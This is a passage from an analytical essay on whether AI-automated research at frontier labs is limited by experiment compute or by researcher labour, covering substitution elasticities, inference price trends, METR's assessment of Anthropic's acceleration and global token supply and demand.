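If the best division already gives researchers only 15% of compute, as in Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, cheaper inference can make research at most 1.4 times as fast at σ = 0.5. But at σ = 0.9, a lab that starts from an even split could go up to 1,024 times as fast, so the limit would hardly matter. An elasticity slightly below 1 therefore isn't enough to make experiments a serious bottleneck.

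In Dean's forecast, the ratio of researcher to experiment compute falls from 6:14 to 6:35 during 2027. The simplest formula couldn't produce this fall, but the rule can. At σ = 0.6, the fall would be the best response to a tenfold rise in inference efficiency over the same period.

### While people still do part of the research

The rule assumes that agents do all the labour. If people also supply an amount H that agents can replace, total labour is H + νK. For σ = 1, the earlier result for a lab with human researchers then becomes

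K = aC − (1 − a)H ÷ ν

or zero if that is negative. Cheaper inference shrinks the second term, so it draws chips to the agents until their share levels off near *a*.

For other values of σ, the same reasoning gives K = sC − (1 − s)H ÷ ν, where s is the share of compute that the rule gives automated researchers when the lab has no human employees. The table shows a lab with 100 chips and *a* = 0.5. Its employees supply as much labour as agents on 200 chips would at the starting efficiency.

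| Inference efficiency | Agents' share, σ = 0.5 | Agents' share, σ = 1 | Agents' share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 10 | 9% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 100 | 7% | 49% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 50% | almost 100% |

Even at σ = 0.5, the agents' share rises at first, because agents are replacing people as well as competing with experiments for chips. It starts to fall only when agents supply most of the labour. Because all three columns start with a rise, Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents doubles roughly every month can't show which σ is right.

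Agent use also rises before most of the gain in progress. At σ = 1, a fourfold increase in inference efficiency moves a quarter of the chips to agents but speeds up progress by only 6%. A hundredfold increase makes progress 3.6 times as fast.

Agents may be unable to do some of the tasks that people do. If so, cheaper inference could cause the lab to run short of people before it runs short of chips for experiments.

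### How fast inference is getting cheaper

Estimates based on benchmarks show the fastest price declines. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

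Prices fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). The price of a given level of performance also fell more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A lab that runs its own model never pays that premium, so its inference efficiency probably rises more slowly than the early price cuts imply.

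Other methods find slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5 to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and estimated each model's ability from benchmark scores. At constant ability, the price per token fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Much of the gap may arise because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu measures price changes across the market. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of models, but it moves the index by 0.49 log points a year, which is two-thirds of the measured decline.

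For a lab with a fixed number of chips, labour per unit of compute is what matters, so the part of the price decline due to cheaper chips doesn't count. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites growth of about 1.3-fold a year in training compute per dollar. Dividing 13 by 1.3 gives a tenfold annual rise in ν, the same as in the worked example. Tenfold is probably near the top of the plausible range.

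Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI does all the research, the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years". This would take two years if ν rose tenfold a year, and more than six if ν grew only as fast as Zhu's prices fall. If compute starts evenly split between researchers and experiments, a hundredfold gain in ν makes progress 3.3 times as fast at σ = 0.5, 10 times at σ = 1 and about 50 times at σ = 2.

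### The price of inference relative to experiments

The worked example assumes that experiments stay as expensive as before. But many improvements make experiments cheaper too. If μ is the amount of experimentation that one unit of compute supplies, the rule becomes

K ÷ (C − K) = (a ÷ (1 − a))^σ × (ν ÷ μ)^(σ−1)

A chip that does everything twice as fast doubles both ν and μ, so progress doubles and the best division of chips between researchers and experiments stays the same. The lab has a reason to move chips only if an improvement speeds up one use more than the other.

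New chips favour inference somewhat. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) rates chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by peak arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines this index with sales data and compares the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit compute. Capacity for running agents therefore rose about 1.8-fold per unit of peak compute. If experiments depended only on peak arithmetic, this change would move an even split to 43% for researchers at σ = 0.5, or to 64% at σ = 2. The real shift would be smaller, because trial training runs also benefit from more memory and faster links.

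Serving optimisations favour inference more strongly. In the estimate of how many copies 100,000 chips could run, caching the model's earlier work raised the number from 9,000 to 100,000. An ordinary pre-training experiment gains nothing from that cache. Higher cache hit rates could raise the number of copies further. Quilici and colleagues advertise rates above 95% for their coding-agent benchmark, compared with 92% in the test behind the estimate. At 95%, an agent would process about a third less new input, and the same chips could run roughly a third more copies.

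Even these optimisations reduce the compute that some experiments need, because experiments use inference too. In Zhou and colleagues' *Athanor* campaign, evaluations and sampling took 39% of GPU-hours. If all inference became ten times as efficient, experiments with that mix would need 35% less compute. Starting from an even split at σ = 0.5, researchers' best share of compute would then fall to 28%, and progress would increase by a factor of 3.2. If experiments needed as much compute as before, the share would fall to 24% and progress would increase by a factor of 2.3.

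Better training algorithms matter even more. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability halves about every 4.5 months, a 6.3-fold improvement each year. If inference efficiency rose tenfold in a year and a lab's experiments kept the full benefit of better algorithms, inference efficiency would grow by only 1.6 times as much as experiment efficiency. At σ = 0.5, the best share of compute for automated researchers would fall from 50% to 44%, and progress would rise almost eightfold.

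A lab keeps that full benefit only if it can learn what it needs from trial models that are as capable as before. If it instead uses better algorithms to train more capable models and has to test ideas on those, each test may take at least as much compute as before.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated attempts

Falling token prices haven't made completed tasks cheaper for the typical customer. According to Zhu, the price per task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of a token fell. This is consistent with Roodman and Bye's 13-fold decline, which tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, whereas customers who always want the best answer keep moving to models that use more tokens.

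A lab could easily use up its efficiency gains in the same way. If inference for a given model took one-thirteenth as much compute, but the lab's agents wrote four times as many tokens per task, ran on a model twice as large and needed 1.5 times as many attempts, those increases would multiply to 12. Each finished task would then take about 92% as much compute as before.

Newer models give labs more reason to let their agents think for longer. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at about the most compute they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. If an early reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 trained with at most 100,000 tokens per problem, giving it a million probably wouldn't have helped. Tillman believes labs learned to get past this limit only in the last year, and perhaps only in some fields. Longer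 reasoning, better management of what the model keeps in its context, and larger teams of agents could all increase the amount of compute that models can use productively.

Tillman expects the largest gains on tasks where an AI can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or hacking. Much AI research is probably like this, since a small change in a model's test score is easy to see, although choosing which question to study probably isn't.

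The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the shift toward longer reasoning brings a lasting burden, because a company pays for inference every time it uses a model but can spread the cost of training over many uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any particular level of ability falls quickly, so work that needs very long reasoning today may soon need much less. A lab at the frontier could still keep facing high costs, since it would keep moving on to harder problems.

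These forces reduce the number of agents a chip can run, but they don't necessarily reduce the research labour it supplies. A lab chooses how long its agents think, so if it lets each one write four times as many tokens, it presumably expects to get more research that way than by running four times as many agents. Inference efficiency falls only when the work gets harder, so that the amount of reasoning that used to produce a useful idea no longer does.

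Longer thinking may also reduce the number of experiments needed, as it seemed to in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. If that holds at larger scale, labs that use their efficiency gains for longer thinking will run short of experiments later than labs that use them to run more agents.

### Two estimates of σ

The only two estimates of σ for AI labs, 2.58 and −0.10, both come from Whitfill and Wu and contradict each other. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

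Both use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu assume that labs minimise their costs, and estimate how much compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% change in relative prices goes with a 1% change in compute per employee, σ is 1.

The estimates differ because they count experiments differently. In the first version, a given amount of compute is always equally useful for research. In the second, research needs experiments near the scale of the largest training runs, so the same compute is enough for fewer experiments as those runs grow.

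Suppose the price of chips halves relative to wages and labs respond by giving each employee six times as much compute. In the first version, this is a very strong response, and σ is about 2.6. But if the largest training runs also become six times as big, each employee can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. Each experiment uses six times as many operations at half the price per operation, so it costs three times as much relative to wages. If labs still run the same number per employee, they must consider experiments very hard to replace, and σ is zero.

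If compute starts out evenly split between automated researchers and experiments, a tenfold rise in inference efficiency would raise the researchers' best share to 97% at σ = 2.58 and make progress 6.6 times as fast. At σ = 0, their best share would fall to 9% and progress would be only 1.8 times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
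|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for hidden causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the second column of estimates but less so for the first, where a different calculation of chip prices brings σ below 1. Even so, an elasticity of 0.89 implies only a weak bottleneck. Starting from an even split between researchers and experiments, progress could still become hundreds of times as fast if automated researchers cost nothing to run.

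The data on research compute are the weakest part of both estimates. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to all four labs in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments that a lab can run, which is the input whose effect the second estimate is meant to measure. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

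The ratio has probably changed. Epoch AI's figures suggest that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and a smaller share in 2025. A change from year to year matters for σ, which would be the same under any constant ratio.

Whitfill and Wu give one statistical reason to doubt the first version, which uses raw compute. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed enormously. This test also relies on the invented research figures, though, so neither number is precise enough to guide how a lab allocates its chips.

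Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and they trace the disagreement to the same question. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that a compute shortage would keep software improvements alone from setting off an explosive acceleration. It is unclear whether they must, and further research could make small experiments better predictors of large ones' results. By Whitfill and Wu's count of near-frontier experiments, halving the size of the runs needed to learn the same things would help a lab as much as doubling its research compute.

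### The compute behind past innovations

Barnett provides more direct evidence on how large experiments have to be. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments behind each one used, based on the paper that introduced it. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s.

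The training runs in the paper that introduced the transformer together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. One modern chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 30% utilisation, could repeat them all in 37 hours. An automated researcher with 0.7 of a chip for experiments would need just over two days.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways to do the same calculation, so nobody had to train a model to see whether the results were as good. Some still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many processors, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

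Among the other innovations, the operations used for experiments grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38. This lies between Whitfill and Wu's two assumptions. Experiments grew, but a little more slowly than OpenAI's spending on compute, which has roughly tripled each year according to Epoch AI. If a lab's computing power also tripled each year, it could run about 1.2 times as many of these experiments as the year before.

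Researchers' use of compute may also have grown faster than their need for it. Projects with more hardware tended to use more operations, and Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

Other gaps in the data point the opposite way. Published papers leave out most failed attempts, and many also leave out later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. The list also excludes post-training and whatever closed labs have kept secret. A lab with half a million agents would produce a great many ideas that look good at small scale, and Barnett's data mostly omit the compute needed to test them at larger scale.

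If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs training runs will take about 10²⁴ operations on hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. Each project would last about 39 days at 30% utilisation. A lab with 350,000 experiment chips could run 350 of them at a time, or about 3,300 a year. That is one project a year for every 150 of its 500,000 agents.

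## Are labs now short of researchers or of experiment compute?

The formulas for dividing compute predict a serious shortage of experiments only when σ is low, and nobody has measured σ well. Outsiders had a chance to look for such a shortage inside a leading lab in the autumn of 2026, when METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

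METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which makes it harder to tell what the lab is short of.

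### A doubled pace of progress

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase. The company's own figures were similar.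 In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but its private central estimate was just below a doubling.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

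Training compute isn't the same as experiment compute, though. METR also said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about the dispute that followed. This could mean that Anthropic has more chips than its researchers can use, that the researchers can get by with fewer experiments, or that the company expects to get more chips as it needs them. Researchers would be the binding constraint only in the first case.

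### What Anthropic's staff say

Several employees said that writing code used to hold them back. Brinsa reports that one told METR people had skipped some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Barlark quotes a researcher who said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another credited "claudification" with letting them run many more experiments at once. Someone identified as Researcher A was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

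Researcher A distinguishes writing the code for an experiment from knowing which experiment is worth running, which the formulas combine as labour. Suppose the two matter equally, so that labour is the square root of the product of code and ideas. If agents make code ten times as plentiful and do nothing for ideas, labour rises 3.2-fold. With a weight of 0.55 on labour and no extra chips, progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, but further improvements in coding would bring smaller and smaller gains.

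These statements are a small selection from about 15 interviews, and they don't all agree. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. That would be consistent with a lab that was short of people, but not with AI explaining four-fifths of the speed-up.

In March 2024, the researchers interviewed for *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* expected compute to be the main limit. They were asked to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, with enough additional compute to run them. Most thought the running time of experiments would slow progress. One said it was already slowing progress, because tasks were waiting for chips. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast with 900 times the labour, which implies a weight on labour of 0.10 to 0.44. Duplicated work among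 the copies could explain part of the difference from Greenblatt's 0.55.

The 2024 interviewees also predicted that faster coding would allow many more small experiments, because these mainly require coding time. They expected it to help large experiments less, because researchers already remove most bugs at small scale before they start a big run. Later accounts from Anthropic fit this prediction. But there were only five interviewees, and they were imagining a fully automated company before agents did much research.

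### How much more productive the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

A model's abilities depend on both its algorithms and its training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Better algorithms depend on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at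 the faster pace, so Cotra's final guess for the gain in labour is about 10 times.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

Cotra's calculation depends on how much experiment compute researchers had. If Anthropic gave its researchers two to three times as much as they would otherwise have had, labour would also have needed to grow only two to three times, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

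### Would a faster lab also buy more chips?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had every reason to do this. Researchers who produce more ideas can make use of more chips to test them. The argument uses Greenblatt's exponents, with labour L and experiment compute E:

progress = L^0.55 × E^0.45

Suppose each unit of progress is worth v to the lab and each unit of experiment compute costs p. The lab should keep buying compute until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

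0.45 × v × (L ÷ E)^0.55 = p

Labour and compute appear here only as the ratio L ÷ E, so if v and p don't change, the ratio can't either. A lab whose labour doubles should therefore also double its experiment compute. Progress then doubles, compared with a 1.46-fold rise if experiment compute stays the same.

When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase in log progress and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI directly and 36% to extra experiment compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

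The main step works for any formula in which doubling both inputs doubles progress, although the size of each share depends on the weights. With a weight of 0.9 on labour, AI's direct part would be 72%. Tadepalli thinks a weight that high is implausible because, by Epoch AI's estimates, labs spend less on staff than on research compute, but this comparison is weak evidence while good researchers are scarce.

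The argument fails if the compute budget is fixed, because the lab can't buy more experiments however productive its researchers become. All of the 80% is then due to AI. The researchers must also have improved more, because producing AI's part of a doubling (a factor of 1.74) requires labour to grow 2.7-fold if experiment compute is fixed, but only 1.74-fold if compute grows with it.

METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% can both be right, because they can measure different things. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the whole 80%, including the part that came from the extra chips. The 44% is what AI would have contributed if experiment compute had stayed on its old path.

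As Cotra summarises Anthropic's safety policy, its threshold for dramatic acceleration requires a doubled pace that is plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Her summary leaves open how to count compute that a lab buys because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

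### Rising prices and slow adjustment

Tadepalli concedes that the price of compute probably isn't constant. A lab that wants more chips for experiments has to buy them in a tight market or take them from training and customers, and either way each additional chip costs more. According to Barlark, AI's share reaches 80% in Tadepalli's calculation only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

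If the price rises in proportion to E^γ, the same reasoning as before gives AI this share of what AI and extra compute achieve together:

AI's share = 1 − 0.45 ÷ (1 + γ)

A 2.5-fold rise per doubling means γ = 1.32 and a share of 81%, which matches Tadepalli's threshold. But the 81% is a share of only the part that AI and compute explain together. Multiplying it by METR's 80% gives 64%, which can be compared with the 44%.

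Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips. AI's share would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier labs didn't review their compute allocation every month. Even with monthly reviews, though, a lab that knew exactly what it wanted could still have to wait for a data centre to provide more chips.

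The formula also leaves out duplicated work. If doubling both labour and compute raises progress only 1.41-fold (λ = 0.5, applied to the two combined), extra chips are worth less as the research effort grows. The lab then buys fewer chips even at a constant price.

| What happens to experiment compute | AI's share of what AI and compute explain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
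| It grows in proportion to labour | 55% | 44% |
| The lab makes half of that adjustment | 71% | 57% |
| Its price doubles with every doubling | 78% | 62% |
| Its price is constant, but λ = 0.5 | 78% | 62% |
| Its price rises 2.5-fold with every doubling | 81% | 64% |
| It stays on its old path | 100% | 80% |

AI's direct part is around 60% in the four middle rows and extreme only in the first and last. The figures fall if experiments are hard to replace with more thinking, because the lab will pay more to keep them. In that case, Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the joint effect stays under 75% even if the price quadruples with each doubling.

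### What Anthropic's spending implies

For Tadepalli's main case to hold, experiment compute must be about 1.74 times what it would have been without the more productive researchers. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of this. The company's compute spending grew about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025, and You finds the same rate with 2026 included. Only compute above that trend can help explain faster progress, because the lab already needed the trend growth to keep up its old pace as ideas became harder to find.

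In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 3.8 times as much on compute as a year earlier, which was no higher than the trend of fourfold yearly growth. In the third quarter it spent $9.8 billion, 30% more than the roughly $7.5 billion it would have spent if it had followed that trend from the second half of 2025. If research's share of compute also rose from 60% to two-thirds, research compute was about 45% above trend.

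With an exponent of 0.45, an extra 30 to 45% of compute accounts for 17 to 24% of a doubled pace, instead of Tadepalli's 36%. AI's direct share would then be 56 to 63%. The estimate is rough because it uses spending to measure compute. Short-term contracts made Anthropic's compute unusually expensive that quarter, so the real increase was probably smaller. But Anthropic could also have increased its experiment compute without changing the total, by moving chips from final training runs.

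Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen faster since October 2025, but its total compute spending didn't exceed the old trend until the summer of 2026. Before then, extra compute could have contributed much to the faster gains only if the company had moved chips from other uses to experiments.

The short-term contracts are evidence of a shortage, because a company that pays well above its usual price for about half of a quarter's compute must value additional chips highly. The accounts don't show whether it wanted the chips for researchers or for customers.

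### OpenAI's record number of experiments

A more direct measure is the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record at OpenAI in August 2026. The compute available to researchers had also grown. More capable agents and more chips would each raise the count, as illustrated by a hypothetical lab with 100 experimenters and enough chips for 100 experiments a day.

- The experimenters have time to prepare only 50 experiments a day, and half the chips are idle. Agents then double the number they can prepare. The count rises from 0.5 per person to 1.
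- The experimenters already prepare 200 experiments a day, and half of them wait for chips. The lab then doubles its chips. The count rises from 1 per person to 2.

The count doubles in both labs, although extra chips would not have helped the lab with idle chips and extra agents would not have helped the lab with a queue. The lab with a queue could also have doubled its count by running smaller experiments, without any new chips or agents. Its count could also have doubled if people who ran few experiments had stopped running any, because they would no longer have counted as active experimenters.

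OpenAI's record makes it unlikely that all its experimenters were waiting for a fixed number of chips while experiments stayed the same size, because agents could not then have increased the number of experiments. To learn more, outsiders would need to know how large the average experiment was and how long it waited for chips.

### What agents do with a larger budget

EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs that varies the compute budget. The benchmark has 21 long tasks in six areas. Each agent gets 12 hours on an ordinary processor and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on compute and data. Its score comes from tests it doesn't see. In 28% of attempts, agents added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained a model from scratch.

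| Model | $10 | $50 | $200 | Points gained per doubling of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | – | 29.6 | 0.9 |

Opus 5.5's score rose about as much with each doubling of its budget between $50 and $200 as between $10 and $50. It showed no sign of levelling off, so the model was plainly short of compute at this scale. Even the largest budget is small, since $200 buys 100 chip-hours at $2 each, about what an agent with 0.7 of a chip would get in six days.

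Research skill limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's score far more than money did. With $200 it scored much lower than Opus 5.5 did with $10. Opus 5.5 also gained over three times as many points from each doubling of its budget, as one would expect if good researchers and compute make each other more valuable. If that pattern holds at larger scale, each improvement in the agents will make chips more valuable, and chips could soon become the main constraint for a lab that now lacks research skill.

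Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and a point near the top of the scale may not be worth the same as one near the bottom. Agents could also buy model tokens through the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from more inference instead of more experiments.

AI agents still lack research skill in some kinds of work. On small problems with a clear score, such as Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tasks, the best models design experiments about as well as people. But OpenAI's agents still need help with many longer tasks, and people do nearly all the high-level planning. None of these tests measures whether an agent can choose a research direction that proves useful months later. Researcher A could therefore still be short of ideas after benchmark scores stop showing a shortage.

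### Telling the shortages apart

A lab can be short of labour to run experiments, ideas worth testing, or chips. Each shortage should have different visible effects inside the lab. Experts disagree wildly about the wider question of whether limited compute or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would stop AI from rapidly improving itself, so *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for settling it with tests.

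| Observation | Short of labour | Short of ideas | Short of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips set aside for experiments | Often idle | Idle, or busy with minor variations | Busy, while promising tests wait |
| More agents, same chips | More useful results | More experiments, few more useful results | A longer queue |
| More chips, same researchers | More idle chips | More experiments, few more useful results | More useful results |
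| Share of experiments that lead to an adopted change, as agents multiply | Stays about the same | Falls | Rises, because researchers can be choosier |

The length of the queue is the easiest of these to measure, but it is also the most likely to mislead. When agents can propose experiments with almost no effort, a queue will form in any lab, and most of the experiments in it may not be worth running. To find out whether the queue reflects a real shortage, researchers would have to rank the waiting experiments by expected value and run a random sample from lower down the list. If those turned out nearly as useful as the experiments at the top, the lab would be short of chips.

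A lab could learn more by giving some randomly chosen teams 20% more chips for a month and others 20% more agent labour. In a lab that was strictly short of chips, the first group would complete 20% more experiments and the second group no more than before, a difference large enough to detect. A mild imbalance would be hard to detect with a few dozen teams in one month. With Greenblatt's exponents, for example, the extra chips would raise progress by 8.6% and the extra labour by 10.5%.

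Outside evaluators may be able to collect some of this evidence. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They will monitor measures such as how much of the research AI does and how the company allocates its compute. If they also recorded how long promising experiments wait to run and how many lead to a change that the lab keeps, they could tell whether more compute or more good ideas would help the lab more.

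## How freely can chips move between customers, training and research?

A lab short of compute for experiments may get chips faster by reassigning those that serve customers than by renting new ones, but this reduces the revenue that pays for future chips.

### What a chip earns from customers

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what it costs to move compute from customers to research. In the first half of 2026, the company spent at most 18 cents on serving per dollar of revenue, so each dollar of serving compute earned at least $5.50. It spent 55% of its revenue on compute, and about two-thirds of that went to R&D. If those proportions held, taking $1 of compute from an average customer would give research $1 of compute now and cost it about $2 of compute later.

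However, a lab would take compute from its least valuable customers first. On the same figures, moving compute to research breaks even if that compute was earning about $2.70 per dollar. Free ChatGPT users, who accounted for 40 to 50% of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025, earn it much less than that in the short run, although some later subscribe.

The calculation assumes that a lab pays for compute out of revenue, but investors can cover any shortfall for a while, as they did for Anthropic in the first half of 2025. The calculation also leaves out the revenue that research brings in when it leads to a better model, which is the commercial reason for doing research.

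A lab can turn revenue into chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal costs up to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's compute bill for 2025.

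OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A lab with enough money can therefore still expand research and serving at the same time by outbidding other users. This gets harder as the leading labs grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they use about 80% of the total.

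OpenAI's finance chief has said the company passes up some opportunities because it lacks compute, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* summarizes an interview with the company's president. It reports that OpenAI's two top priorities are a personal assistant and an agent for difficult work, and that it didn't have enough compute for both at once. OpenAI had already moved compute from its video product, Sora, to another line of models.

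### Token demand and supply

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could supply and how many tokens customers might want. The supply estimate assumes that the open model Kimi K2.6 runs on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, with each user getting at least 35 tokens per second. Those chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

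The calculation compares the time that a rack of 72 chips needs for arithmetic with the time it needs to move data from memory. The two can happen at once, so the slower one determines the total time. If B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the basic version for GB200 chips gives 1.5B milliseconds for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds for moving data. The 869 milliseconds are spent loading the model's weights, which all users share. Adding users therefore raises the rack's output until there are about 869 of them, when arithmetic becomes the slower part. Epoch AI then adjusted the full version of the calculation to match 111 real test runs, which cut its estimate for a rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

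Longer inputs need more arithmetic and memory for each user, so the same chips generate far fewer tokens. They could generate 20 billion tokens per second when requests have 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when requests have 128,000.

Epoch AI based one estimate of demand on heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. About 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers use AI daily. If those daily users all matched the Meta or Apple figure, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

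Token use has been growing about tenfold a year and supply about 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold each year. At those rates, the estimates imply the following dates.

| Input tokens per request | Supply of output tokens per second | When demand catches up, starting from 200 million | When demand catches up, starting from 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | After 4.3 years | After 1.5 years |
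| 25,000 | 6 billion | After 3.2 years | After 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | After 10 months | Demand is already eight times supply |

The dates are very uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing today's tokens are. Much of the growth could come from small models that need few chips. Including the other 60% of the world's compute would delay every date by about ten months. But the estimate assumes that all chips serve customers. If labs kept half the chips for research, demand would catch up about eight months sooner.

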